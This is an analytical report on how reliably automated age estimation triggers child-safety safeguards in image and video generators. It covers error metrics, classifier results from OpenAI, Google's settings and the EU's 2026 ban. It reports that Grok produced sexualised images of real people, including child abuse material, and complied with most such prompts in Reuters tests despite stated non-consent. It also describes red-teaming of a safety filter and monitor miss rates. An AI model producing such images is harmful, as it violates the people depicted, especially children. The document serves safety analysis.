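# Reliability of automated age estimation as a trigger for safeguards in generative AI

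## How software estimates age and where generative AI uses it

Age estimation software predicts how old a person is from an image, without identifying the person. Alcohol sellers and adult websites use it to check their customers, and companies that run image generators and chatbots have also adopted it. These companies use it to trigger an age gate, a rule that applies stricter safeguards when an age estimate or label falls below a set limit, usually 18. For instance, an image generator may refuse to edit a photograph of a child, and a chatbot may withhold some material from a user who seems to be 15. People disagree about whether the estimates are accurate enough to decide when such rules apply, partly because they count different mistakes under the same name.

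### From picture to age

Most systems first detect the face and crop the picture around it; some also crop the whole body. A neural network then converts the crop into features, a long list of numbers that summarise patterns in the pixels, such as the texture of skin or the proportions of a jaw. Instead of specifying these patterns by hand, developers run the network on photographs of people whose ages they know and adjust it until its estimates come close to those ages. Checks on live users add a liveness test to check whether the camera is pointing at a living person or at a printed photograph or replayed video (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*).

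The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of age estimators. Its report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) explains that face recognition software trains on pairs of photographs with identity labels and compares two images to see whether they show the same person. An age estimator needs only one photograph, which the operator can delete after getting the estimate.

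An age estimate may be a number, a band or a label. Of the six commercial systems that Hanaoka and colleagues tested, three gave ages in whole years and three gave fractions of a year. An estimate with a margin of error is effectively a band, so 25 plus or minus two years means 23 to 27. A label only classifies a person as a "minor" or an "adult". Numbers have a practical advantage because an operator can choose the cut-off afterwards and change it, whereas a label has the cut-off built in. A purpose-built yes/no classifier doesn't seem to be more accurate, either. The NIST test allowed developers to submit one alongside their estimator, and none did better than comparing the estimated age with the limit.

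The method a network uses to turn facial features into an age has a fairly small effect on accuracy. Some networks treat every year of age as a separate category and pick the likeliest. Others output a single figure, or answer a series of questions about whether the person is older than 10, older than 11 and so on. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) compares such methods on the same data. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, six of them had average errors between 5.8 and 6.2 years when the network had first trained on face pictures from the film site IMDb, and between 7.5 and 7.7 years when it started from scratch. The earlier training therefore reduced the average error by well over a year, while the choice of method changed it by less than half a year.

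### Three families of estimator

Specialised face models came first. They take only a cropped face as input and are small. A typical one from 2018 has 12 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They are also fast enough to make checking every upload feasible. The systems in the NIST test took between 27 and 268 milliseconds per picture on one processor core. But they need a visible face, so they may give no estimate for someone who has turned away from the camera or whose face is behind a phone.

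*MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) is a neural network that estimates age and gender from a crop of the face and a crop of the whole person. It still gives usable estimates when the face isn't visible, and in the paper's comparison it was more accurate than people across most age ranges.

The newest family consists of general vision-language models, which answer questions about images and text. These models are not trained specifically to estimate age. The operator supplies a picture and asks how old the person is, or whether the picture contains a child. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tested several and found them competitive with purpose-built software, though their answers change with the wording of the question. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models now outperform specialised ones, but that they sometimes recognise a face and answer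 from memorised information. They are also far larger than specialised models. Gemma 4, the largest open model in that study, has 31 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as MiVOLO.

Face models, MiVOLO and vision-language models can all serve as child detectors. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. With the face models and MiVOLO, they estimated the age of everyone in an image and flagged the image if the lowest estimate was under 18. They asked the vision-language model LLaVA whether the image contained a child, once with a definition of "child" in the question and once without.

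### True age, apparent age and legal age

True age is the age on a birth record, apparent age is how old a person looks, and legal age is the threshold that a law or policy sets. Software trained on known birth dates estimates true age from appearance alone. An age gate then compares that estimate with the legal age as if the estimate were the person's true age.

People born on the same day can look years apart in age. Hanaoka and colleagues sort the causes by how quickly they change. Lighting, focus and lens distortion vary from one photograph to the next. Make-up, glasses, facial hair and moisturiser vary from day to day. Sun damage, creases and jowls build up over decades, at different speeds in different people, while high cheekbones, thick eyebrows or a square jaw are largely inherited and often associated with sex or ancestry. An ideal estimator would ignore everything on this list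 that does not depend on age, but estimators also rely on some of these features, such as creased skin, as evidence of age.

The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, in much the same pose. NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures and tested six age-estimation systems on them. From one day to the next, the estimates differed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years, depending on the system, although little had changed except his hair, his clothes and the light in the room. All six systems also overestimated his age, typically by around five years. Hanaoka and colleagues could not tell whether Kalina looks old for his age or the software picks up something outside the face. They also leave open whether a network can extract information about age that human observers miss. If it cannot, better engineering will not completely close the gap between apparent and true age.

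Operators who know that age estimates can be wrong use a buffer threshold, a cut-off set above the legal age to leave room for error. For a legal limit of 18, a common choice is 25. Anyone whose estimate is 25 or more goes through, and anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age in another way.

### The two mistakes and how to count them

An age gate can treat a person under 18 as an adult (a missed minor) or a person of 18 or over as a minor (a wrongly flagged adult). The table below uses 100 invented pictures, each of one person, and software that flags everyone it estimates to be under 18.

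| Pictures | True age | Estimated age | Gap in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14 | 15 | 1 | Minor, flagged |
| 2 | 17 | 20 | 3 | Missed minor |
| 12 | 19 | 17 | 2 | Wrongly flagged adult |
| 8 | 22 | 23 | 1 | Adult, passed |
| 60 | 30 | 34 | 4 | Adult, passed |

The base rate is the share of minors among everything the system checks. Here it is 20%, because 20 of the 100 pictures show minors. Recall is the share of pictures of minors that the system flags, which is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that show a minor. The system flagged 30 pictures, and 18 of them showed minors, so its precision is 60%.

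Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. For N pictures with true ages a and estimates â,

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |â − a|

which here comes to (18×1 + 2×3 + 12×2 + 8×1 + 60×4) / 100, or 2.96 years. MAE is the usual headline figure, and for an age gate it is a poor one. The 60 thirty-year-olds account for 240 of the 296 years of error in the table, and none of that error changes a decision. Software that got all 60 exactly right would have an MAE of 0.56 years and would still make the same 14 mistakes. Hanaoka and colleagues, who use MAE as their main measure of accuracy, warn against it for yes/no age checks on related grounds: it does not reveal how many estimates are large overestimates, and those are what let minors through.

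Precision depends on the share of pictures that show minors as well as on the software. Suppose the same system, flagging 90% of minors and 15% of adults, checks 1,000 pictures of which only 20 show minors. It will flag 18 minors and 147 adults, so precision falls from 60% to 11%. A precision figure from a test set with many children is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where most pictures show adults.

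A buffer threshold catches more minors but also wrongly flags more adults. With a cut-off of 25 in the table, the software would catch the two seventeen-year-olds it had missed, raising recall to 100%. It would also flag the eight people aged 22, raising the number of wrongly flagged adults from 12 to 20.

Papers don't agree on what to call these errors. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST use "positive" for a person who passes as old enough, so a false positive is a minor who gets through and a false negative is an adult whom the system stops. Creţu and colleagues use it for a picture flagged as containing a child, so a false positive is a flagged picture with no child in it. For the 100 pictures, the NIST definition gives a false positive rate of 10% (two of 20 minors), and the child detector's definition gives 15% (12 of 80 adults). A reader who applies one definition to a "low false positive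 rate" reported under the other will confuse missed minors with wrongly flagged adults.

Definitions of a minor also vary, and changing the definition can affect measured accuracy more than improving the model would. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives full counts for the under-18 classifier in Sora, the company's video generator. On 4,974 test pictures, the classifier flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, a recall of 97.9%, and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults, or 2.6%. (The counts show that the card swaps the accuracy figures for realistic and fictitious adults.) Precision was only 81%, mainly because the classifier also flagged 323 fictitious children, such as cartoons and sketches, which OpenAI's policy at the time allowed unless they were sexual. Creţu and colleagues define a child as any depiction of a human under 18, including drawings and partial bodies. By that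 definition, the 323 flags are correct and the 727 fictitious children that passed are misses. For the same classifier output, precision rises to 98% and recall falls to 71%.

### Where an estimate acts

A company can first use age estimates when it filters the pictures that will train its model. A model trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content may combine the two, even if its training data included no abusive images. To prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations, according to Creţu and colleagues.

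The filters are meant to find children in collections of millions or billions of pictures from the web. Hardly any of the photographs come with a record of the person's age, and drawn figures have no true age. The test of the filters therefore compared their results with human judgement, and it left out 63 of 10,000 pictures because the labellers could not agree. The filters delete the pictures they flag from the collection. Wrongly deleting one picture of an adult matters little, but the errors add up. The filter with the highest recall, which combined LLaVA with a search for child-related words in captions, removed 27% of a collection in which about 7% of the pictures showed a child.

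Once the model is running, a service can check each picture that a user uploads. The software estimates the age of the person in the picture, who may be the user, the user's daughter or a stranger. If the picture is a photograph, that person has a true age, but the service does not know it and the uploader may not either. The safeguard that a flag triggers has varied by product. Sora refused to turn a picture of someone under 18 into a video. Its successor accepted some uploads showing a possible minor but applied tighter content limits to everything generated from them, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI has since discontinued both, closing the Sora app in April 2026 and scheduling developer access to end in September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

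When OpenAI launched image editing in ChatGPT in March 2025, it blocked all edits to uploaded pictures of photorealistic children. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the classifier it used, which sorted uploads into "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult" and "photorealistic child". OpenAI tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children, and the test results fit that choice. Recall for children was 97% and precision was 80%, while the classifier labelled only 78% of adults as "adult". It also counted a picture with both an adult and a child as "child". That is a sensible way to protect children, but it makes the software more likely to misclassify group photographs of adults, because each extra face is another chance of a mistake. At the 15% rate in the invented table, and if the errors were independent, the software would flag a picture of five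 adults more than half the time.

More recent systems assess age as part of a broader check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a multimodal model that evaluates the uploaded picture and the written request together and blocks generation if the input breaks policy. The same picture of a teenager might then be allowed with one request and blocked with another, which would not be possible with an age label alone.

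Images the model generates are a harder case, because a wholly invented person has no true age, only an apparent one. The prompt may state an age, but the figure may not look it. An estimator will still return a number, because a neural network produces an output for any image. That number can only be checked against the judgment of human viewers, who can disagree about whether a figure looks 17 or 20. The law does not settle the matter either. US law defines CSAM by reference to a person under 18, while the legal status of drawings and other fictional depictions differs from country to country.

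If a picture is flagged at this stage, the user usually never sees it. ChatGPT's monitor runs a second time on the finished image before it is released. Sora's output check sampled two frames a second and blocked the whole video if it classified the video as unsafe. Google has let outside developers choose the rule. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three settings for its Imagen models: people of all ages, adults only, or no people. The adults-only setting filters out images of children, according to Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel*, a page for app developers. The page also announces the closure of Imagen from June 2026 and points developers to Google's Gemini image models. Those models' filters still have a "Child" category, and Google Cloud lists one error code for a prompt that triggers it and another for a finished picture.

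The last use of age estimation is on the user's own face. ChatGPT first estimates age from account data. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. An adult wrongly placed in the under-18 version can then verify their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the verification company Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

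In this setting, the age estimate is used to loosen safeguards, whereas a flag on an upload tightens them. An adult who passes regains full access, but a minor mistaken for an adult gets it too. The user is also present, has a true age and can often prove it with a document, so a doubtful estimate need not be final. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) rates facial estimation as widely available but inaccurate near the age threshold, and argues that a workable system has to accept several kinds of evidence so that a user who fails with one can try another.

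## The case for acting on an age estimate

Companies can act on age estimates without believing that they are always right. They have to decide how to handle an uploaded photograph within seconds, and an estimate of the person's age is usually the best evidence they have in that time. If they also set the rule cautiously, most errors will be small inconveniences for adults.

### An estimate compared with the alternatives

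To apply a rule about children to an ordinary photograph, a company has to judge age from the picture itself. The uploader may be able to prove their own age, but not that of a cousin or a stranger in the picture. A company that demanded documents for everyone in a group photograph would hold the identity papers of people who had never used its product. OpenAI uses Safer, a tool from Thorn, to check every upload against a database of known abuse images, but an ordinary holiday photograph of a child won't be in that database.

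Human reviewers could estimate age, but not before every generation. According to OpenAI, some 300 users made more than 500,000 requests during nine months of early access to Sora. Spending 30 seconds on each would take a reviewer nearly 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The reviewer's estimates, like the software's, would also be based only on how old a person looks. Automated checks can run while the user waits for the output. OpenAI ran some of Sora's checks during the seconds the model took to make a video, and kept human review as an extra layer for possible child-safety violations.

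The operator still has to decide what to do with doubtful cases, and supporters of caution argue that the two possible errors are not equally harmful. Missing a minor may let someone alter a photograph of a real child, while wrongly flagging an adult means that someone loses one edit or picks another picture. Suppose an operator considers a missed minor 19 times as bad as a refused edit. It should then refuse whenever the chance that the picture shows a minor is above 5%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (5% × 19 = 95% × 1). Most of the borderline pictures it refuses will show adults, a result the operator has chosen to accept. A buffer threshold applies the same reasoning to an estimate in years.

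Joanne Jang led work on model behaviour at OpenAI when the company launched image editing in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), she argues against broad restrictions, which feel safe and are easy to write but undervalue everyday uses and ignore everything people never get to make. OpenAI therefore loosened its rules on public figures and offensive content, but where a decision involved people under 18, "we decided to play it safe". Jang doesn't explain why lost benefits should carry less weight for pictures of children, though the greater harm of wrongly allowing an image than of wrongly blocking one would be one reason.

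An age estimate can also make a service more permissive, because a company that can't tell adults from children has to apply the same limits to photographs of both. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads that showed any photorealistic person. Six months later, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), it let users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that they had consent, but kept its strictest limits for pictures of children and people who look young.

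### What OpenAI measured in 2024 and 2025

Sora's under-18 classifier, which OpenAI described in December 2024, predicted whether an image showed someone under 18 and whether the accompanying caption referred to a minor. Sora was less strict with text than with uploads. If a user only typed a request for a scene with a child in it, Sora could still make the video, but with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

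OpenAI built ChatGPT's photorealistic-person classifier, which has three labels, on the earlier classifier and published the new classifier's results in March 2025. The "child" label blocked only edits, so ChatGPT would still generate a photorealistic child from a written description if its other policies allowed it.

The test set for the newer classifier had close to 4,000 images, about half of them photorealistic pictures of people. The table presents both sets of results in the same terms.

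| | Sora, December 2024 | ChatGPT, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic pictures of children | 1,589 | 1,113 |
| Missed minors | 34 (2.1%) | about 33 (3%) |
| Realistic pictures of adults | 1,370 | 919 |
| Wrongly flagged adults | 36 (2.6%) | roughly 180 to 206 (20% to 22%) |
| Precision for children | 81% | 80% |

OpenAI gave rates rather than counts for the ChatGPT classifier, so the counts in that column are calculated from those rates. A recall of 0.97 for children means about 1,080 of the 1,113 got the "child" label and 33 did not. A recall of 0.776 for adults means 713 of the 919 got the "adult" label and 206 did not. OpenAI doesn't break down the labels of those 206. However, the classifier recognised 99% of the photorealistic people as such, whatever age it gave them, so it can have labelled only about 20 pictures "no photorealistic person". It must have labelled nearly all of the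 206 adults as children.

The precision figures are easier to misread because the errors they count include non-photorealistic images. Precision for children was 0.80, meaning that about 270 of the roughly 1,350 pictures labelled "child" did not show a photorealistic child. At most 206 of the 270 were photorealistic adults, so at least 50 were drawings or other images that the classifier mistook for photographs. Precision for adults was also 0.80, with about 180 of the roughly 890 pictures labelled "adult" being wrong. At most 33 of those 180 were missed minors, and the rest were non-photorealistic images, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of the pictures passed as adults showed minors.

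The two classifiers missed similar shares of minors, but the later one wrongly flagged about eight times as large a share of adults. OpenAI's tuning towards "child" would explain the extra flags, but it should also have reduced missed minors, and the later classifier's recall was slightly lower than Sora's. The test sets were different, and the later one may have contained more teenagers and young adults. OpenAI did not publish the ages of the people in the pictures or how it established them. It called both classifiers "highly accurate", which is fair for the average share of missed minors but hard to reconcile with wrongly flagging one adult in five.

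These figures also date from 2025, and OpenAI may have since retrained or replaced the software they describe. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its later card for Images 2.5 report how well the whole safety system blocks prohibited images, but give no separate results for an age classifier.

### From refusals to tighter limits

OpenAI presented the ban on editing photographs of children as a launch rule that it would review, and it is unclear how long the ban lasted. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, an OpenAI policy page from July 2025, tells users to get explicit consent before editing a picture of any real person and doesn't mention a separate ban for children. In May 2026, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, still listed a block on "image input with photorealistic depictions of minors" for gpt-image-1, an earlier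 model. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't state a rule either way.

When Sora 2 switched from refusals to tighter limits, a wrong flag became less harmful, because a wrongly flagged adult could still get a video. By March 2026 the stricter limits covered what OpenAI called "kids and young-looking persons", so a 23-year-old who looks 16 fell under the rule by design. This wording partly answers the objection that software can only judge apparent age, because the rule now covers people based on how old they look, but it doesn't help a 16-year-old who looks 23.

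### Google's adults-only setting

Google applies caution by default to AI-generated people. Newer models keep Imagen's adults-only option as one value of the personGeneration setting. If the developer doesn't choose a value, the model determines whether to generate people at all, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference page updated in April 2026.

Google Cloud rejects requests for its video generator, Veo, to depict children unless the developer has selected the most permissive value, "allow_all", and Google has put the project on an allowlist. A reply to matstops in the Google developer forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* quotes a rule that Veo 3 and 3.1 accept only the adults-only value in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Microsoft similarly blocks photorealistic images of minors by default in the OpenAI image models on its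 Azure cloud service. Customers can request access, and Microsoft approves those on the enterprise tier automatically.

A filter that blocks every generated child also blocks the sexualised ones, without a second judgement about what counts as sexual. But it also blocks a lot of harmless work. In *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a developer complains that Veo refused to animate a grandfather and grandson walking along a forest path, although Google's Gemini model had produced the still. The developer calls this a false positive, but Google Cloud lists the error code under "Child" and the scene includes a boy, so the filter seems to have been right about age. The developer had selected "allow_all", but not being on the allowlist would explain the refusal.

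Other complaints follow the same pattern. *Request allowlist access for personGeneration* is a post from a Brazilian company that makes picture books featuring its customers' children. The company had to ask Google for an exemption even though it collects parental consent and produces only stylised illustrations. In *What User Guidelines Have I Violated?*, a post on Adobe's user forum, FlexAce (2025) asked why Adobe's tool wouldn't animate a balloon in a picture. Someone replied that the request was innocent but that the tool could not edit images of children "under any circumstances".

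None of these people ran into an error in age estimation. Parents, advertisers and publishers can lose out under a cautious rule even when the software estimates age correctly, so the number of wrongly flagged adults understates the harm the rule does. Forum posts can't show how often this happens, since people seldom post about a picture that was allowed.

### What the case has to show

Defaulting to caution works only if the software misses few minors and wrongly flags a tolerable number of adults, and if a wrong flag has mild consequences.

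OpenAI's figure of 2% to 3% of minors missed is a good start, but an average over all children can hide a high miss rate among older teenagers. If 111 of the 1,113 children in the ChatGPT test were 16 or 17, and all 33 misses were in that group, the classifier would have missed 30% of the group and still had a recall of 97%. Supporters therefore need results by age, especially for the years just below 18.

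Supporters of acting on an age estimate can reply that a minor mistaken for an adult still has other protection. ChatGPT's limits on erotic images applied to pictures of adults too. OpenAI tested them on 364 examples from people who had deliberately tried to break its rules on erotic content, and the full system avoided prohibited output in 97.9% of cases. Missing a minor is therefore less dangerous than it would be if the age label were the only safeguard. However, the test wasn't designed around misclassified minors, so it doesn't measure how well the other checks would protect them.

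The figures for adults are weaker. Refusing one adult photograph in five would be a serious fault in an editing tool, because many people would encounter it within their first few uploads. In an OpenAI test meant to resemble everyday use, the full system allowed 99.3% of acceptable requests. But those requests were text only, so the test didn't measure how often the system refuses photographs of adults.

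The third condition holds for ordinary edits. Under the 2025 rules, the "child" label led to a refused edit, while the severe penalties were for CSAM. OpenAI reports CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and immediately bans the accounts involved. An age estimate can bear on these penalties when the picture is sexual, because whether it counts as CSAM may depend on whether the person in it is 17 or 19. An operator that reported or banned a user based on an age estimate alone could no longer argue that its mistakes only deny adults an edit, and it would need much better evidence of age than it needs to refuse an edit.

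## The case against letting an age estimate decide

An operator can reduce the harm from wrong age estimates without improving the software, by making fewer decisions depend on age. It could refuse sexualised edits of any real person who has not consented, whatever their age. It could also judge each request as a whole and treat apparent age as one piece of evidence. The EU wrote a form of the consent rule into law in 2026, and ChatGPT's image checks already assess whole requests.

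### A rule that ignores age

An age gate is least reliable for people close to 18, because a small error in the estimate can change the outcome. If a service refuses to make sexualised edits of anyone, whatever their age, the error makes no difference, even if the software mistakes every sixteen-year-old for an adult.

The rule also protects adults. In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI add permanent safeguards to its chatbot, Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). She wants Grok to stop making sexualised images of her. A perfect age estimator would have classed her as an adult, so a safeguard that depended on age would have let her photograph through.

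To apply a consent rule, a provider has to judge whether the picture shows a real person, whether the result would be sexual and whether the person agreed. Software seems to recognise real people more easily than it estimates their age. OpenAI's 2025 classifier recognised 99% of photorealistic people but labelled only 78% of the adults correctly. Consent is harder to judge, because nothing in a photograph shows it. Refusing sexualised edits of every uploaded photograph of a person would deny them to consenting adults too, but the provider wouldn't have to guess at anyone's age or wishes.

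Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban on tools that make sexualised deepfakes without consent. They argued that existing EU rules, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly deal with how such images spread on platforms. They also called for a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person.

### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 to add two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December. The first applies regardless of age and covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, where age matters.

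A provider breaks either prohibition if it offers a system intended for making such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of an ordinary system that lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator therefore doesn't become illegal just because one user once got a nude picture out of it. Under the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recitals' examples include refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, but not age estimation by name.

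Companies that break the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services. It is too early to measure the ban's effect. A day after it began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

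The consent prohibition doesn't cover all sexualised edits. The recitals exclude cartoonish depictions and realistic partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. Someone who edits a photo to put a classmate in a bikini may humiliate her without producing anything the prohibition covers. A provider that wants to stop such edits has to write its own broader rule, as X and xAI did for Grok in January 2026.

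### What xAI changed after the Grok scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, and links the figure to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

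Vergnolle also examined three risk reports that X had to file under the Digital Services Act. X had interpreted the protection of minors narrowly, concentrating on age assurance and minors' access to the platform. One report rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item", and none assessed Grok. Checking users' ages could not protect a child whose photograph an adult had uploaded. X had the wrong priorities, but that isn't an argument against estimating the age of the person in the picture.

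On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but subscribers could still make the same images. Within a week X's safety team said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal, according to the German broadcaster DW. Neither content rule depended on the person's age, and both went further than the EU's later consent prohibition because they covered bikinis.

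The announcement covered the Grok account and Grok within X. It didn't mention the standalone Grok site, as The Washington Times (2026) noted on 15 January. The newspaper also found that free users could still alter pictures on X that day with an edit button. A reporter at The Verge later uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in the app, on X and on the website, where he didn't need an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

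Nine Reuters reporters ran a larger test after X had announced the changes. Grok still made sexualised images when they warned that the subjects had not consented, according to *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026). According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round (82%), and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), but with so few prompts, the drop could be chance.

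Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so companies can evidently enforce a rule like this, at least against plain requests. Grok's results therefore point to weak safeguards at xAI more than to a flaw in the rule. The changes had some effect. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X no longer produced images in the same large numbers. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok was still hosting explicit fakes in June.

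### Invented people and lawful adult content

Supporters of age gates can accept a consent rule for real people and still point out that it doesn't cover invented people, who have no identity and cannot give or withhold consent. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU ban through the European Parliament, told members that the ban concerned "real people, not synthetically created people", according to Tech Policy Press. The ban's recitals also exclude nude images of unidentifiable people from the consent-based prohibition.

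A provider that refuses all sexual images doesn't need to know how old an invented person looks. OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT in March 2025 was close to this, since OpenAI aimed to prevent erotic images in general. But a provider that allows lawful adult content has to distinguish an invented adult from an invented child, and it can't use consent to do so. The EU's prohibition on child sexual abuse material requires the same distinction. It takes its definition from a 2011 directive that includes sexual depictions of "any person appearing to be a child", so apparent age is the legal test for those depictions.

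Images of consenting adults raise a smaller problem. Under the recitals, a provider whose system is intended for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. It also needs to know that this person is an adult, because a seventeen-year-old's agreement would not normally make the image lawful. But someone who can give consent can usually also show a document proving their age, so the provider need not rely on an estimate.

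Many requests are not clearly sexual, and for these the consent rule is awkward for real people too. A provider may be willing to show an adult, but not a fourteen-year-old, in swimwear or a romantic scene. A rule that covers only nudity allows the edit for both, while one that covers all revealing clothes also blocks a shop's tool for trying on swimsuits, which the EU recitals specifically exempt as long as it exposes no intimate parts. Supporters of age gates can fairly say that only the person's age determines whether such an edit is acceptable.

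### Apparent age as one signal

Age may matter more for some requests than for others. Suppose a photograph shows someone who could be 17. Brightening the sky behind them is harmless whatever their age, but putting them in a swimsuit may not be. An age gate that blocks all edits of minors treats the two requests alike.

The calculation in the case for caution can be extended to cover this. If missing a minor is k times as bad as wrongly refusing an adult, the operator should refuse when the probability p that the picture shows a minor satisfies

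p > 1 / (k + 1)

With k at 19, the cut-off is 5%. For the sky edit, k might be 0.1, and the operator should allow the edit unless the probability that the person is a minor is above 91%. For the swimsuit edit, k might be 99 and the cut-off 1%. If the software estimates the probability at 10%, the operator should brighten the sky and refuse the swimsuit edit. These values of k are invented, but an operator who thinks the harm varies between requests can't justify using one cut-off for all of them.

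Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for public download in 2022, had a crude version of this approach. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, published the code for the generator's safety checker in the Diffusers software library. The checker used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how closely each finished picture matched 17 stored concepts. If the picture exceeded the similarity threshold for any concept, the software replaced it with a black image.

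Before making those comparisons, the checker compared the picture with three "special care" concepts. If one matched, it added 0.01 to the picture's scores on the 17 others, in effect lowering their thresholds by 0.01. The developers released the concepts only as numbers. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered their likely meanings by comparing the numbers with those for ordinary words. The 17 concepts were sexual and the three special ones described young children.

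A match with a child concept never blocked a picture by itself, but it raised the picture's score for sexual concepts. If a sexual concept had a threshold of 0.200, a picture scoring 0.195 would pass without a child match, but with one its score would rise to 0.205 and the checker would block it. A picture scoring 0.150 would pass either way, so the checker would not block an ordinary picture of a child at breakfast. The child match was also a weak safeguard near the legal limit, because a concept describing young children is unlikely to match a seventeen-year-old.

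### Reasoning monitors in ChatGPT

ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI described in April 2026, replaced such fixed scores with a model that can consider context. Classifiers first check the user's written request. A "safety reasoning model", trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then examines the text and pictures sent to the image generator, and later the finished image. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt to catch malicious edits.

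OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts written to produce many kinds of prohibited images, including violent and sexual ones. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus, then counted how many of the violating images its checks would have stopped. The test covered both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before producing an image.

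| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images violating policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught only by the prompt check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violating images caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

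The share of violating images that the checks missed was about three times as high in thinking mode as in the other mode. But OpenAI had trained the model in thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless images, so it produced far fewer violating images in that mode. Missed violating images made up just under 1% of all generated images in both modes.

The results also support checking more than the image. In standard mode the image check missed 87 violating images, and the prompt check caught 60 of them. Age estimation software given only a cropped face would have had none of the information in those prompts.

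OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 and reported results by type of content. Sexual-content prompts still led to an unsafe image reaching the user 0.52% of the time with Sunburst, 1.04% with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between these rates. The percentages match one, two and four unsafe images from a set of 193 prompts. If the set did have 193 prompts, Sunburst's true rate on prompts like these could be nearly 3%.

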